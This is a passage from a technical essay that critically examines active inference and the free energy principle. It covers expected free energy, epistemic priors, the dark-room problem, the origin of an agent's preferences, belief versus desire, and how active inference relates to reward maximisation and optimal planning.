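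The theory now attributes to the internal states a belief that also covers the particle's own actions. Friston and colleagues write that a strange particle looks as if it believes it is conservative, and that it therefore acts to minimise expected free energy. They express its behaviour as minimising a generalised free energy, which Parr and Friston proposed in 2019 and which treats future observations as hidden variables.

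This provides a system with beliefs about its own behaviour, which had been an unsupported assumption in the self-consistency argument. But those beliefs have little content, because in the equation above the expected free energy of an autonomous path equals its surprisal. A particle that "expects to minimise expected free energy" therefore expects to behave as it usually does. The same would be true of a strange particle that never explored.

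### Writing the score into the model

Another proof leaves the physics aside and changes the generative model. Planners that search through policies with hand-written algorithms fit badly with a principle on which all processing minimises variational free energy, according to de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They add factors called epistemic priors to the generative model. The planning section described a version of this scheme, and the algebra shows what the factors do. Without unknown parameters, they are

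p̃(π) ∝ exp( H[q(s|π)] )

p̃(s) ∝ exp( −H[q(o|s)] )

Variational free energy contains minus the average logarithm of every factor in the model. The logarithm undoes the exponential, so the prior over policies contributes −H[q(s|π)], which combines with the agent's preferences over states to form the risk. The prior over states contributes H[q(o|s)], which is the ambiguity. The total is

F = E[ G(π) ] + KL( q(o, s, π) ‖ p(o, s, π) ) + constant

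A further factor adds novelty in the same way.

The same construction works for almost any score. A modeller who wanted an agent to seek ambiguous observations could use exp(+H[q(o|s)]), and the proof would still hold. Variational inference gives no reason to choose the factors that produce G, so the theorem assumes the information term instead of deriving it. In a later version of the work with the same title, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) acknowledge that they constructed the priors so that expected free energy would appear. The theorem is still useful because it lets planners use the standard tools of variational inference.

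These priors are also odd because they depend on the posterior, whereas a prior normally expresses what an agent assumes before inference. The model therefore changes whenever the belief does. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal under a fixed model, but here the model is not fixed until the process has settled.

Even the "constant" can vary, because normalising the prior over policies in the 2025 proof adds ln Σ exp(H[q(s|π)]), which depends on the belief q. For an agent with two policies, one that leads to a single state with certainty and one that leads to either of two equally likely states, this term is 1.10 nats. It would fall to 0.69 nats if the agent became certain which state each policy leads to. If the repeated updating described in the planning section converges, the resulting belief has the lowest free energy for the priors it generates, but another belief,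 with its own priors, may have lower free energy.

The enlarged free energy is not yet a complete objective for planning. Waldeck notes that choosing actions in response to states requires another entropy term, which cancels a reward that variational free energy gives for random actions. This term is the correction for luck described in the planning section.

Nuijten and colleagues tested the epistemic priors in three environments. The first is a T-shaped maze like the one in the planning section. In the second, the Reactivity Maze, a cue shows which of two places is the goal, but leaving the cue puts the agent in a random place, so it has to adapt. The agent can also settle for a smaller, safe reward. In the third, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only nine cells at a time. The table gives success rates over 200 episodes in each maze and 100 in the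 door-and-key task.

| Objective | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | Door and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational free energy with preferences | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| The same with the correction for luck | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Variational free energy with preferences and epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |

In the two mazes, agents without epistemic priors never visited the cue. Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the priors are both necessary and sufficient for the information-gathering that distinguishes active inference. Sufficiency is unsurprising given how they built the priors, but the claim of necessity is less secure. In these planners, future actions can depend at most on the agent's location, not on what the cue showed. Only a bonus could therefore make looking worthwhile, as with the rock checks in the planning section. In the door-and-key task, where the agent can come across the key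 by moving around, the priors did not raise the success rate.

The structure of the plans matters as well as the score. In the Reactivity Maze, an agent that scored fixed sequences of actions by expected free energy succeeded in 61% of episodes, while a tree search that used the same kind of score but branched on possible observations succeeded in 94%. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, argue that an agent in this maze needs both a reason to seek information and the ability to adapt its later actions. Their planner lets later actions depend on which place is the goal, even if the agent has not visited the cue. Without the epistemic priors, the agent can plan as though it will know the goal anyway, so it again has no reason to visit the cue.

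### Rival definitions

The two versions of the theorem derive different expected free energies when the agent has parameters to learn. In 2025, de Vries and colleagues counted as ambiguity all the uncertainty about an observation given the state, including uncertainty that comes from not knowing the parameters. The 2026 version counts only the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the parameters.

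In the lever example from the planning section, the agent has seen too little of one lever to know how often it gives food, but has a firmer estimate for the other. Under the 2025 definition, ambiguity minus novelty is 0.50 for the unfamiliar lever and 0.67 for the familiar one. Under the 2026 definition, the values are 0.31 and 0.64. The change doubles the preference for the unfamiliar lever, from 0.17 to 0.34 nats. The same style of proof supports either definition. De Vries and colleagues also define a score for preferences over observations, which has different information terms, and note that a similar derivation applies to it.

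*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) asks whether the usual formulas all follow from a single definition. They do follow from one, but nobody has justified it, and it restricts what an agent can prefer. The agent's preference distribution over observations must be one that the likelihood could produce from some distribution over states. A thermometer that is right 80% of the time, for example, reads "warm" between 20% and 80% of the time, whatever the temperature, so an agent that relied on it could not have a preference distribution that gives warm readings a probability of 0.9. Another definition has a justification, but only two of the formulas follow from it: risk over states plus ambiguity, and a version in terms of energy and entropy. The split into preferred outcomes and information gain, which the two-door example uses, does not follow from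 it.

Roman Leventov, who writes about AI safety, holds that active inference is inspired by the free energy principle, not derived from it. This fits the existing proofs better than the claim that every agent must minimise expected free energy under the principle. It also leaves modellers free to try scores other than expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues encourage this and mention empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. If Leventov is right, an experiment that supports a planning model based on expected free energy is evidence for that model and its rule for choosing actions, but not for the free energy principle.

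## Where an agent's goals come from

The agent at the two doors looked for food because a modeller had set the probability of food in its preference distribution to 0.6. Supporters of the free energy principle propose a source for such numbers other than a modeller's choice. They hold that an animal prefers the states that animals of its kind usually occupy, so the steady-state density is also its preference distribution.

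### The dark-room problem

If organisms act to keep surprisal low, it is puzzling that they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing changes in it and they could predict their sensations perfectly. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, presents it as a dilemma. If an agent takes its probabilities from the raw frequencies of its sensations, it can best reduce surprise by blocking its senses or finding a dark room. But if it may use any model, then for any behaviour there is a model that makes it unsurprising, and the principle becomes true by definition.

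Friston answers by distinguishing the entropy of the sensations, H(s), from their average surprisal under the agent's own model, H(s|m). Entropy depends only on how varied the sensations are, and a dark room does minimise it. The principle concerns average surprisal, and an animal whose model predicts light and food will find prolonged darkness improbable. Friston adds that some animals do live in caves and that their models predict caves. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". It gives an inborn aversion to dehydration as an example of the priors that define what an animal finds surprising.

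Whether a dark room attracts a surprise-minimising agent therefore depends on the agent's model, and even a realistic model can favour staying in the dark. Suppose the model describes a person who spends a third of all hours in the dark, mostly asleep, and divides the rest equally among twenty other scenes, each with a probability of one thirtieth. Darkness then has a surprisal of 1.10 nats and each other scene has 3.40. If the agent scores each moment separately, its least surprising plan is to stay in the dark permanently, even though its model describes someone who spends two-thirds of the time elsewhere. Friston says that an agent with a good model also expects to keep moving between states. That would help, but the model would then have to assign probabilities to sequences of states, not just to single moments.

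Hunger would also give the agent a reason to leave the dark. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to a full stomach, whatever the scene, being hungry in the dark has a surprisal of 5.70, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will go out for a meal and then come back. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, remove this reason by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. They doubt that anyone would stay in it, but the agent in this example would.

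In reply to an earlier piece by Sun and Firestone, Anil Seth and colleagues had argued that leaving the room raises prediction error only in the short term, because what the agent learns outside improves its later predictions. In planning models, the information gain in expected free energy favours actions that the agent can learn from. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* concludes that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves" the dark-room problem for agents with suitable preferences. The table applies the score to the example. It leaves out hunger and assumes that each place on a street always looks the same.

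| Option | Expected surprisal under preferences | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the dark | 1.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Walk down an unfamiliar street, where any of the twenty scenes may appear | 3.40 | 3.00 | 0.41 |
| Walk down a street the agent knows by heart | 3.40 | 0.00 | 3.40 |

Information gain explains curiosity well enough, but it doesn't explain why people return to what they love. An agent that seeks information leaves for the unfamiliar street, and will keep going out as long as it can find streets it cannot predict. It prefers even the dark to a familiar street. Sun and Firestone point out that people replay favourite songs and reread poems they know well. A terminally ill patient may take a long-awaited trip that will improve very few later predictions. Sun and Firestone also complain that Seth and colleagues do not say how far ahead the agent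 looks, since looking ahead over a day, a lifetime or the history of a species would each give different behaviour.

In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) offer another reason to leave the dark room. They reject the common description of the priors in these models as "optimistic", because an agent that expected darkness, or even doom, would seek it out by the same mechanism. They propose instead that agents come to believe that conditions tend to deteriorate everywhere. The dark room therefore seems less predictable the longer they stay, and they move on in the hope that somewhere else will be safe for a while. An occupant would leave even the Homeostatic Room for this reason, but only if they kept expecting trouble in a place that never produced any. The proposal also doesn't explain why the occupant would choose a concert over another dark room.

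### Putting the goal in by hand

Sun and Firestone's deeper objection is that priors for favourable outcomes reintroduce desires under another name. Being optimistic roughly means expecting what one wants. One person's optimistic prediction is a feast with friends and an ascetic's is a day of solitary meditation, because they want different things. Sun and Firestone also argue that evolution cannot settle what counts as favourable, since the ascetic is not bound by evolved drives.

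Thornton makes a related point with four camera robots at a football match. All four minimise surprise, but they assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's outline. Another does nothing. A third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, whose pattern suits its model, and the last recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment. Clark objects that this assumes a niche and a period over which to average. A wood supports many species, and it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be its optimal inhabitant.

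Natural selection can explain why an animal has the priors it has, but this explanation depends on facts about food, predators and mates. These facts do not follow from the requirement to minimise free energy.

Programmers supply an artificial agent's preferences themselves. According to Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, programmers have taken these preferences from the rewards that a reinforcement learning agent would receive, from the objectives of the task or from expert demonstrations. This is no worse than economists taking a person's utilities as given, and it is a problem only for someone who claims to derive an agent's goals from the free-energy principle.

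### Usual, necessary and wanted

Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'*, describes the distribution behind that claim as covering the states that an animal typically visits and has to visit. A body temperature near 37 degrees fits both descriptions, and most people also want it. But being typical, being necessary and being a goal are generally separate properties. A state is typical if the system visits it often, necessary if it keeps the system alive, and a goal if it guides the system's choices.

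According to Bruineberg, an animal's regulatory system cannot directly observe which states are viable, so it works with an estimate, and regulation succeeds if the estimate is close enough. Under a scalding shower, every observation supports the hypothesis that the water is too hot, but the bather treats being scalded as extremely unlikely and turns the tap. Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who manipulates the world until the evidence favours the theory "I am alive".

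The table gives five cases in which the usual, the necessary and the wanted differ.

| Case | What the agent has usually done | What would keep it alive | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A toddler learning to walk | Crawled | Crawling or walking | Walking |
| A dying patient planning a last trip | Stayed at home | Rest and treatment | The trip |
| A smoker trying to stop | Smoked | Not smoking | Not smoking |
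| A parent outside a burning house with a child inside | Kept away from fires | Staying outside | The child's safety |
| A mathematician working on an unsolved problem | Failed to solve it | Solving it or failing | A proof |

A density based on past frequencies gives the wrong goal in every row. If the smoker lights up on 95 mornings out of 100, smoking has a surprisal of 0.05 nats and abstaining has 3.00, so the density implies that the smoker's goal is to smoke. This leaves out the desire to quit, which explains why the smoker buys nicotine patches, even if a defender is right that the smoker also wants to smoke. Viability gives the right goal for the smoker but the wrong one for the patient and the parent, and it does not settle the other two cases.

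Sun and Firestone describe a similar conflict, in which a person on the way to a night out predicts from experience that they will drink too much, so they take less cash than usual and ask friends to keep an eye on them. People often try to prove their own predictions wrong in this way. If predictions worked as goals, the person's prediction would instead make them drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, might encourage them.

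### Replies for the hard cases

The path-based version of the principle helps account for growth. Friston and colleagues interpret the most likely paths as the trajectories a system prefers. Most infants go from crawling to walking, so this is a typical path, even though a toddler who has learned to walk seldom goes back to crawling.

Danger is harder to handle. Suppose birds eat nineteen out of twenty caterpillars before they can pupate. A probability density over whole lives then gives most of its probability to being eaten. A modeller can avoid this by counting only the paths on which the caterpillar survives, on the grounds that the principle describes a thing only while it exists. That gives the right answer for caterpillars, but it also means that no animal can have a preferred path that leads to its own death.

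A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal. The modeller can treat the colony as the thing that lasts, and the sting as part of the colony's typical path. The parent at the fire might belong to a family, a village or a species, and the modeller would have to choose which one to treat this way. The last trip raises a similar difficulty, because a density based on other patients may favour staying at home, while the patient's own path includes the trip only because the patient decides to go.

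Another reply relies on models with several levels, in which slow states set the context for fast ones. Friston says that free-energy minimisation works on several timescales, with evolution supplying priors that perception and action use from moment to moment. At a slow level, "I finish what I start" might describe the patient accurately even though each project happens only once, so a familiar pattern can produce a new goal. But "I am careful with money" might describe the same person just as accurately, and how often each has held in the past does not determine which will prevail when the two conflict.

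Having several levels also helps explain how an agent can resist bad habits. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes a dieter whose high-level plan to eat well has high precision. The plan reduces the weight given to the taste of rich food, so the dieter can recognise that cake would satisfy one preference and still refuse it.

Some goals concern things the agent will never observe. For example, a parent who wants a child to be safe may die without learning whether the child is. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston and others define intentional behaviour by preferred hidden states instead of preferred sensations, which lets a model represent such a goal. But they treat the preference as a prior belief that the agent will bring the state about, so the origin of that belief still needs explaining.

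The mathematician's case has a simple counterpart in Junker and colleagues' paper. An agent prefers to see red. It explores, sees only blue and correctly learns that its whole environment is blue. If its preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue, every place now has an expected surprisal of 2.30 nats, so the agent has no reason to go anywhere in particular. It still prefers red, although it has never seen red.

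A programmer can build this agent with the standard tools of active inference because the preference distribution is separate from everything the agent learns about its surroundings. The agent's preferences don't have to match what usually happens, so the models can represent goals it has never achieved. For the same reason, the agent cannot support the claim about steady states.

### Preferences learned from experience

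If agents learned their preferences, nobody would have to enter them. Sajid and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021, and Junker and colleagues examine it in detail. The agent explores, counts how often it meets each outcome, and uses the counts as its preferences. The agents in the planning section used counts in the same way to learn the probabilities in their models. An agent that starts with one count each for "goal" and "obstacle", and then meets one goal and nine obstacles, will have a preference of 0.83 for obstacles and 0.17 for the goal. In the simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal did learn to seek out obstacles.

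Junker and colleagues compare this agent to a diner in a village with one restaurant. The diner happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it is the favourite, and ends up eating it every night. They point out that people can learn from a single bite whether they like a dish. They also object that beliefs and preferences will converge if the same evidence updates both by the same rule, leaving the agent unable to want one thing while expecting another.

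Ovalle and Lucas had more success with a narrower signal. Their agent played Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird falls unless it flaps and has to steer between pipes. The agent received its own position and the positions of the pipes, but not the game's score. It also received a signal that was 1 while it was still in the game and 0 otherwise. It kept a running estimate of how often the signal was 1 and used this as its preference distribution.

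Before it had learned anything, the agent typically lasted between 19 and 62 time steps, so it began with many more 1s than 0s. The same calculation that made smoking the smoker's goal therefore gave the agent a useful goal, staying in the game. If 95% of its signals were 1, leaving the game would have a surprisal of 3.00 nats. As the agent learned which movements kept the signal at 1, it survived for longer, which strengthened its preference for 1s.

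The experiment shows that a preference for survival can develop from frequencies if the agent survives most moments to begin with and monitors the right signal, which Ovalle and Lucas chose. They acknowledge that their model assumes the agent can measure its own integrity, and that it is unclear what an artificial agent's internal variables should be. They also sketch a score with separate terms for viability and higher-level preferences, which could represent the parent's conflict at the fire, but their experiment does not include it.

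### Whether desires are beliefs

Many philosophers follow David Hume in holding that beliefs and desires are distinct and that action requires both. A belief that does not match the world should change, whereas an unmet desire gives its owner a reason to change the world. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reject this division as "an elusive and degenerate duality" and hope to explain behaviour with predictions alone.

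Klein (2018) argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that attempts to solve the dark-room problem with purely predictive brains are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. In a later paper, which Junker and colleagues discuss, Klein adds a difficulty about learning. Suppose that people drink because they predict "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction has to resist evidence, or people would learn from a long walk without water that they do not drink when thirsty. But it also has to change at once when they hear that the tap water is contaminated. A prediction that did both would need a huge list of exceptions prepared in advance. If people have desires separate from their predictions, they can stop wanting tap water while keeping the same beliefs about thirst and drinking.

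Clark proposes that desires are predictions of what one would observe if one acted in a certain way, and that their precision determines how strongly they motivate. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that precision is zero-sum, because giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it. If a prediction is firm enough to bring a person's hand to a mug, the person cannot also register that the hand is still at their side. Yet people can correct a reach halfway when something disturbs it, so they must be monitoring the hand as it moves. Yon and colleagues also point to addiction, in which people may expect no pleasure from a drug and still feel compelled to take it.

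These objections are strong against models in which one prior serves as both belief and goal, as in the temperature example. Junker and colleagues argue that they don't apply to planning models. In these models, the separate preference distribution guides choices and stays fixed while the agent tries to change the world, so it functions as a desire. Smith and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that some terms in expected free energy correspond to desires as people ordinarily understand them.

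Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's 2022 textbook on active inference still describes a preference as a belief about what the agent will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here is a technical term for a probability distribution, which can act as a belief or a desire depending on its place in the decision procedure. They seem right, because although beliefs and desires can both be written as probabilities, the agent that prefers red and expects blue needs a separate distribution for each and uses the two differently.

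Defenders of the principle can accept this, but they lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive. Yon and colleagues suggested that models with predictions about future actions might restore the distinction between belief and desire. If so, they say, there is a discontinuity between systems with such predictions, like animals, and those without, like viruses. Junker and colleagues also doubt that Bayesian updating can explain how values change, and expect modellers to need a separate learning rule for those changes.

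### Norms from staying alive

Enactive theorists, who hold that mind is continuous with life, look for the origin of goals in how organisms are organised. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) explain in *The Problem of Meaning* that an organism is a network of processes that keep one another going, and that the whole network breaks down if they stop. Enactive theorists call such a system autonomous and its existence precarious. Events can therefore be good or bad for an organism whether or not anybody is modelling it. A bacterium that swims towards nutrients and away from poisons is regulating its own chances of survival, an ability these theorists call adaptivity. Nothing is good or bad for a pendulum, even though an observer can describe two coupled pendulums as inferring each other's states.

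This standard does not depend on how often an agent is in a given state. A bacterium in a dish without sugar is doing badly even if it has never been anywhere else.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, conclude that the free energy principle, as it stands, is in tension with the enactive view, and that people who treat the two as naturally compatible have misread key enactive ideas. As Kiverstein and colleagues summarise the argument, organisms enter new regimes instead of returning to old ones when embryos develop, insects metamorphose and people acquire skills. A system that returns to its steady state, however, retains no trace of its history.

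Nave (2025), in *A Drive to Survive*, criticises the assumption that a living system must keep exhibiting the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive. Nave sees organisms as inherently unstable. In The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave finds constraint closure more promising. A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being used up by it, as an artery channels blood. In an organism, the constraints form a closed set, because each depends on processes that others channel. The artery's cells, for example, need the oxygen that the blood carries.

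The path-based version of the principle answers part of this criticism, because a path can lead somewhere new. But it still equates what a system prefers with what is most likely, and what an organism needs can differ from both.

Kiverstein and colleagues think the two approaches can be combined. They expect agents that minimise expected free energy to have metastable dynamics, in which large-scale patterns repeatedly form and dissolve without the system ever settling into one. The agent's history could then continue to shape what it does. As far as they know, nobody has yet built such models.

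Survival alone cannot explain why someone takes one last trip, or why a parent enters a fire to save a child. Enactive theorists therefore extend the idea from metabolism to behaviour, and propose that a stable, self-sustaining pattern of activity can have its own norms. A life of travel or of caring for a child might be such a pattern. But smoking twenty cigarettes a day is also such a pattern, and this does not explain why a smoker would want to quit.

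## Whether the rule covers reward-seeking and optimal planning

Most theories of choice represent an agent's goals as rewards. In reinforcement learning and much of economics, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. A general account of goal-directed action should reproduce that agent's choices. Active inference can do so, but only under conditions that remove most of what distinguishes it from these theories.

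### From rewards to preferences

The conversion takes one line. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, give each state *s* the preference

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

where R(s) is the reward for being in the state and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the preferences favour high rewards. The surprisal of a state under C is then −βR(s) plus a constant, so the plan with the lowest expected surprisal is also the plan with the highest expected reward. If food is worth 0.41 and no food is worth 0, setting β to 1 gives preferences of 0.6 and 0.4. The conversion also works backwards, since the logarithm of any preference distribution without zeros can serve as a reward function.

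Any finite list of rewards can be converted into probabilities this way, because exponentials are always positive and dividing them by their sum makes them add up to 1. This holds even for an agent that gets negative reward from food. If "minimising expected surprisal" means no more than this, it covers every reward-seeker because it is the same calculation as maximising expected reward, and it adds no predictions.

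Wei's *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) links the overlap between the two approaches to the complete class theorem. On Wei's reading, for any reward function and any choices, some prior beliefs make those choices optimal. The theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, is more restricted. It applies when someone must act without knowing the true state of the world, and each action has a fixed loss in each state. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. If there are finitely many states and randomised rules are allowed, every admissible rule has the lowest expected loss under some prior over the states.

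So the theorem supplies beliefs for a given loss function. It does not turn losses into probabilities, which takes only an exponential. It also does not cover all behaviour. Suppose food worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open a door or wait. Opening the left door is optimal for an agent that thinks the food is at least as likely to be behind the left door as the right. Wherever the food is, waiting earns 0 and choosing a door by coin toss earns 0.5 on average, so no prior makes waiting optimal.

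### A gamble for food

Expected free energy is expected surprisal minus information gain, so an agent minimising it can choose an option with higher expected surprisal if that option provides enough information. Suppose an agent's preferences are 0.6 for food and 0.4 for no food. It can take guaranteed food, or open a box that somebody filled with food yesterday if a coin landed heads. The box's contents are a hidden state that opening it reveals, so expected free energy here equals the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. The guaranteed food scores 0.51 and the box scores 0.02, so the agent chooses the box.

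A variant of this example replaces the box with a machine that tosses a coin when the agent presses a lever. If the modeller treats the toss as observation noise, the agent has nothing to learn from the outcome. The machine scores 0.71, and the agent prefers guaranteed food.

The odds and the prizes are the same in both cases. The agent's choice depends on how the modeller describes the toss, which the odds and prizes don't determine. The modeller could also describe the machine's toss as a hidden state that lasts a fraction of a second, and the machine would then be equivalent to the box. A defender might reply that the box contains a fact to discover and the machine doesn't, and that curious animals care about discovering facts, but the agent has no further use for this one.

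No utility function over food and no food can reproduce the agent's preference for the box. The expected utility of a fair coin flip lies halfway between the utilities of its two prizes, but this agent ranks the flip above both (certain hunger scores 0.92). If food is better than no food, choosing the box is also inadmissible in Wald's sense, because certain food does as well if the coin landed heads and better if it landed tails. Friston and colleagues cite Wald in their path-based account when they describe noise-free particles as complying with both Bayesian decision theory and optimal experimental design. An agent that maximises the sum of two quantities need not maximise either, and the agent that chooses the box gives up expected reward for information.

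A modeller can correct this by sharpening the preferences. The table multiplies the rewards by β and gives the resulting expected free energies.

| β | Preference for food | Certain food | Box (hidden state) | Machine (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.35 | 2.04 |

The agent chooses certain food over the box once its preference for food exceeds 0.8, because the stakes grow with β while the information gain from a coin-flip never exceeds 0.69 nats. But no single value of β is enough for every gamble. If the box has a 99% chance of containing food, the agent chooses certain food only when its preference exceeds about 0.996. For any preference below 1, a box whose chance of containing food equals that preference scores zero and beats certain food.

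Da Costa and colleagues therefore let β grow without limit. They prove that the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy then also has the highest expected reward. The other terms only break ties, in favour of plans that keep more future states open and lead to less ambiguous observations. (At the limit itself, every plan that might miss the best state scores infinity. The proof avoids this by following the agent's choice as β rises.)

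The restriction that Champion and colleagues found can limit how far preferences over observations can be sharpened. With the thermometer that is right 80% of the time, an agent can prefer "warm" to "cold" by at most four to one. If the two readings differ in reward by 1, β cannot rise above 1.39. Da Costa and colleagues avoid the restriction by defining rewards over states.

*Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) presents expected utility theory, optimal experimental design and several other schemes as special cases of active inference, each obtained by removing terms from expected free energy. This shows that the schemes are related, but removing a term produces a different rule. An agent that minimises the full expected free energy behaves like a reward-seeker only if its preferences are sharp enough or its options happen to be equally informative.

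### KL control and control as inference

Two methods developed outside active inference also turn rewards into probabilities. One is KL control, in which the agent minimises the divergence between its predicted distribution over paths and a target distribution. If the target weights each path by its exponentiated reward and by its probability without control, the agent in effect maximises expected reward minus a penalty for changing how the system would behave without control. When all uncontrolled paths are equally likely, this objective reduces to expected reward plus the entropy of the outcome. Expected free energy has the same form when the agent can observe states directly, so a KL controller would choose the box too.

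Control as inference introduces an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "success", which is more probable the higher the reward. The planner assumes success and infers which actions probably led to it. Rewards are treated as evidence about success, so the method doesn't need to assume that the agent expects to observe what it wants. In its simplest form, the method scores a plan by the logarithm of its average exponentiated reward. In the table below, higher scores are better, and the last two options involve larger stakes.

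| Option | Expected reward | KL control | Inference given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain food | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Coin-flip for food | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| A certain reward of 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coin-flip between 3 and −3 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 2.31 |

A reward-seeker chooses the guaranteed option both times. An agent using KL control gambles for the food because KL control favours a spread of outcomes. An agent using inference given success gambles when the stakes are larger, because the exponential gives extra weight to the chance of a big win. The same reasoning made a walk across thin ice look safe in the planning section. The correction for luck described there removes this optimism by stopping the planner from treating chance events as if it could influence them.

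Neither method, in these forms, gives a bonus for information about hidden states. Active inference adds that bonus to the family, and how much it helps depends on how the planner handles future observations.

### Plans that depend on what the agent sees

Suppose the agent at the two doors may open only one of them, and food is worth 1. "Look, then open left", "look, then open right" and opening a door without looking each find food half the time. A planner that scores fixed sequences by reward therefore assigns no value to looking, and it will never look if doing so reduces the reward even slightly. The contingent plan "look, then open the door the cue indicates" always finds the food, so the cue is worth 0.5.

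Replanning after each observation only partly helps. An agent that happens to look at the cue will then rescore its options and open the correct door. But it has to decide whether to look before it sees the cue, and the scores of its fixed action sequences don't include the benefit of choosing a door based on what it sees.

Friston and colleagues describe a gambling game with the same structure. One of two arms raises the player's winnings and the other lowers them. A third arm reveals which is which, but a player who picks either of the first two cannot switch. They say the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. This is true of fixed sequences, but Bayesian decision theory also allows contingent plans, and a player who considered those would consult the third arm just to increase their expected winnings.

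Their remedy, which they call sophisticated inference, does consider such plans. The agent imagines each action, each observation that might follow, the belief it would then hold and what it would do next. With *b* for its current belief and b′ for the belief after an imagined observation, the score is

G(a|b) = G₁(a|b) + E[ min G(a′|b′) ]

G₁ is the expected free energy of the next step alone, the average is over possible observations, and taking the minimum selects the best following action for each one. Da Costa and colleagues use this minimum, whereas Friston and colleagues average over the following actions, weighted by their softmax probabilities. With the preferences from the planning section, 0.6 for food and 0.1 for each other observation, looking and then opening the indicated door scores 1.61 + 0.51 = 2.12. The standard scheme gives "look, then open left" a score of 1.61 + 0.71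 = 2.32, because it counts learning the food's location twice and gives the agent a 50% chance of finding food.

The search branches over observations as well as actions, so it grows quickly. With four actions and two possible observations after each, searching four steps ahead produces 4,096 branches. Friston and colleagues stop following a branch when its action or outcome becomes improbable, and suggest a threshold of one in sixteen. With that threshold, the agent would not plan its actions after a disaster that had a one-in-twenty chance of happening. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) replaces the tree with dynamic programming, which carries preferences for later states back to earlier decisions. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) extends the tree to two agents by alternating between their moves.

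Da Costa and colleagues prove when these schemes are Bellman optimal, meaning that they earn the most reward possible from every state at every time. They assume the following:

- The problem has finitely many states, actions and time steps.
- The agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.
- Its inferences about hidden states are exact.
- β grows without limit.

Under these assumptions, the standard scheme is optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further. The scheme chooses a first action by summing exp(−G) over all the sequences that begin with that action, including those with later moves the agent would never make once it saw where it was. The recursive scheme is optimal over any finite number of steps.

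The recursive scheme succeeds because in the limit it becomes backward induction, a method that Ernst Zermelo used in 1913 to analyse chess. Backward induction finds the best last move for every possible situation, then the best move before that, and so on back to the present. The theorem shows that active inference can plan optimally, but it does so by becoming this existing method. Da Costa and colleagues also point out that the published version of sophisticated inference generally approximates its beliefs, so in practice the rewards it obtains will depend on how good the approximation is.

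### What a piece of information is worth

Wei's analysis suggests why the information bonus often helps the standard scheme. When this scheme predicts the future, it leaves out the fact that the agent will update its beliefs along the way. It therefore misses what economists call the value of information, which is the reward an observation brings by improving later choices. Wei treats the bonus as a substitute for this value. A reward-driven planner that accounts for belief updates needs no bonus, because it already includes the value of information.

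It is a rough substitute. The table compares the two for cues that reveal the answer to a question whose possible answers are equally likely, before the agent opens its one door. Rewards are measured in nats.

| What the cue reveals | Reward for food | Value of information | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the food is | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Where the food is | 4 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Whether a wall is black or white | 1 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

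The bonus doesn't depend on how much the information affects reward, so it can be as large for learning the colour of a wall as for learning where food is. Wei proves that the reward an observation can add is at most proportional to the square root of its information gain, so an uninformative observation adds no reward. The last row shows that the converse fails, since an observation can be informative and still add no reward.

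Wei then takes two planners that ignore future belief updates, one with the bonus and one without, and derives an upper bound on how much reward each could lose compared with the optimal planner. The bonus reduces this bound only slightly. If no reward exceeds 1 in size and each step of delay discounts rewards by 5%, the part of the bound that depends on information falls by about 5%. Reducing the bound also doesn't guarantee that the planner loses less reward.

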